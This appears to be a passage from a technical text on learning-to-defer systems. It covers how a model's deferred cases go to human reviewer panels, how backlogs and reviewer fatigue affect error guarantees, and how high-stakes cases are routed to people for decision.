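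| Reviewers per deferred case | System error, all 75–25 | System error, half 90–10 and half 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Three | 8.2% | 9.2% |
| Five | 6.6% | 8.4% |

Panels help less in the third column because even five people often miss the majority view when opinion splits 60–40. The operator can save time by asking two people first and a third only if they disagree. This gives the same verdicts as a panel of three and takes an average of about 2.4 reviewers per case when opinion splits 75–25, but it records less about how divided people are.

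Choosing different reviewers does not affect the guarantee on the cases the model keeps, as long as it keeps the same cases. To bound the error rate of the whole system, an operator can compare a random sample of its final verdicts with reference labels from other people. If 55 of 500 verdicts differ from the labels, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 14%. That bound may no longer hold if the reviewers, their instructions or their workload change.

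### When deferrals exceed reviewers' time

Suppose the model defers 3,000 of 10,000 cases a month, but the reviewers can handle only 2,500. The backlog grows by 500 cases a month, so after six months a new case waits more than a month. The guarantee on kept cases still holds, but many users are waiting for an answer.

The operator could let the model keep 500 more cases. If it is wrong on 30% of those, its errors rise from 350 in 7,000 to 500 in 7,500, or 6.7%, which breaks a 5% target. Bondi and colleagues instead set a limit on the deferral rate, then defer the range of scores that gives the highest accuracy within that limit. Deferring 1% of the wildlife images would take people at most about 3 hours a month, compared with 302 hours to check them all. An operator who fixes the workload this way has to accept the resulting error rate. If the operator also sets an error target, there may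 be no threshold that meets both.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats deferred cases as joining a queue, so the penalty for a referral depends on how many cases are already waiting. If a backlog doubles that penalty, the 90% threshold from the earlier example of Chow's rule falls to 80%. Lowering the threshold may be sensible, but a guarantee calibrated at one threshold does not carry over to a lower one.

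An operator can prepare for a growing queue by certifying several thresholds in advance. The binomial procedure that tests thresholds from strict to lenient simultaneously certifies every threshold that passes, so the operator can move between them as the queue changes. Once the operator is using the most lenient one, further deferrals have to wait or go unanswered. If the queue has grown because a news story prompted a new kind of question, the guarantee may fail at any of these thresholds.

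Overworked reviewers may also make more mistakes. If fatigue raised the reviewers' disagreement from 25% to 35%, the system's error rate would rise from 11% to 14%, while the error rate on kept cases stayed at 5%. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy vary with the number of cases a reviewer has already handled, and sets lower and upper limits on each reviewer's workload. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns what each reviewer is good at as cases arrive, and keeps each reviewer's share of the work near a long-run limit.

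### High-stakes cases

An operator may want people to decide every case about matters such as life support or reporting a crime, whatever the model's confidence. That way, a person is accountable for a decision with serious consequences.

Adding this rule after calibration can break the guarantee on kept cases, even though the model is no worse. Suppose the model keeps 7,000 of 10,000 cases and gets 350 of them wrong, or 5%. The rule then sends people 2,000 of the kept cases that are high-stakes but clear, on which the model made only 20 errors. The model now has 330 errors in the remaining 5,000 cases, or 6.6%. The operator should therefore apply the rule before calibrating, as with reviews for a suspected prejudice. Coverage over all cases does not change, because the prediction sets are the same, and the share of all cases that are both kept and wrong falls from 3.5% to 3.3%.

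The rule also raises the reviewers' workload from 3,000 cases to 5,000. If they rush as a result, their verdicts on the contested cases may get worse. Reviewers should also judge high-stakes cases before seeing the model's verdict, since a reviewer who knows that the model was confident may simply approve its answer.

The system also has to recognise which cases are high-stakes. Someone who asks whether to keep a promise to a friend may have promised not to call an ambulance, and a list of topics would miss that. An operator could train a classifier to flag high-stakes cases and calibrate its threshold on examples that people have labelled high-stakes, as with the guarantee for contested cases. To guarantee that at least 99% of high-stakes cases go to people, on average, the operator needs at least 99 such examples.
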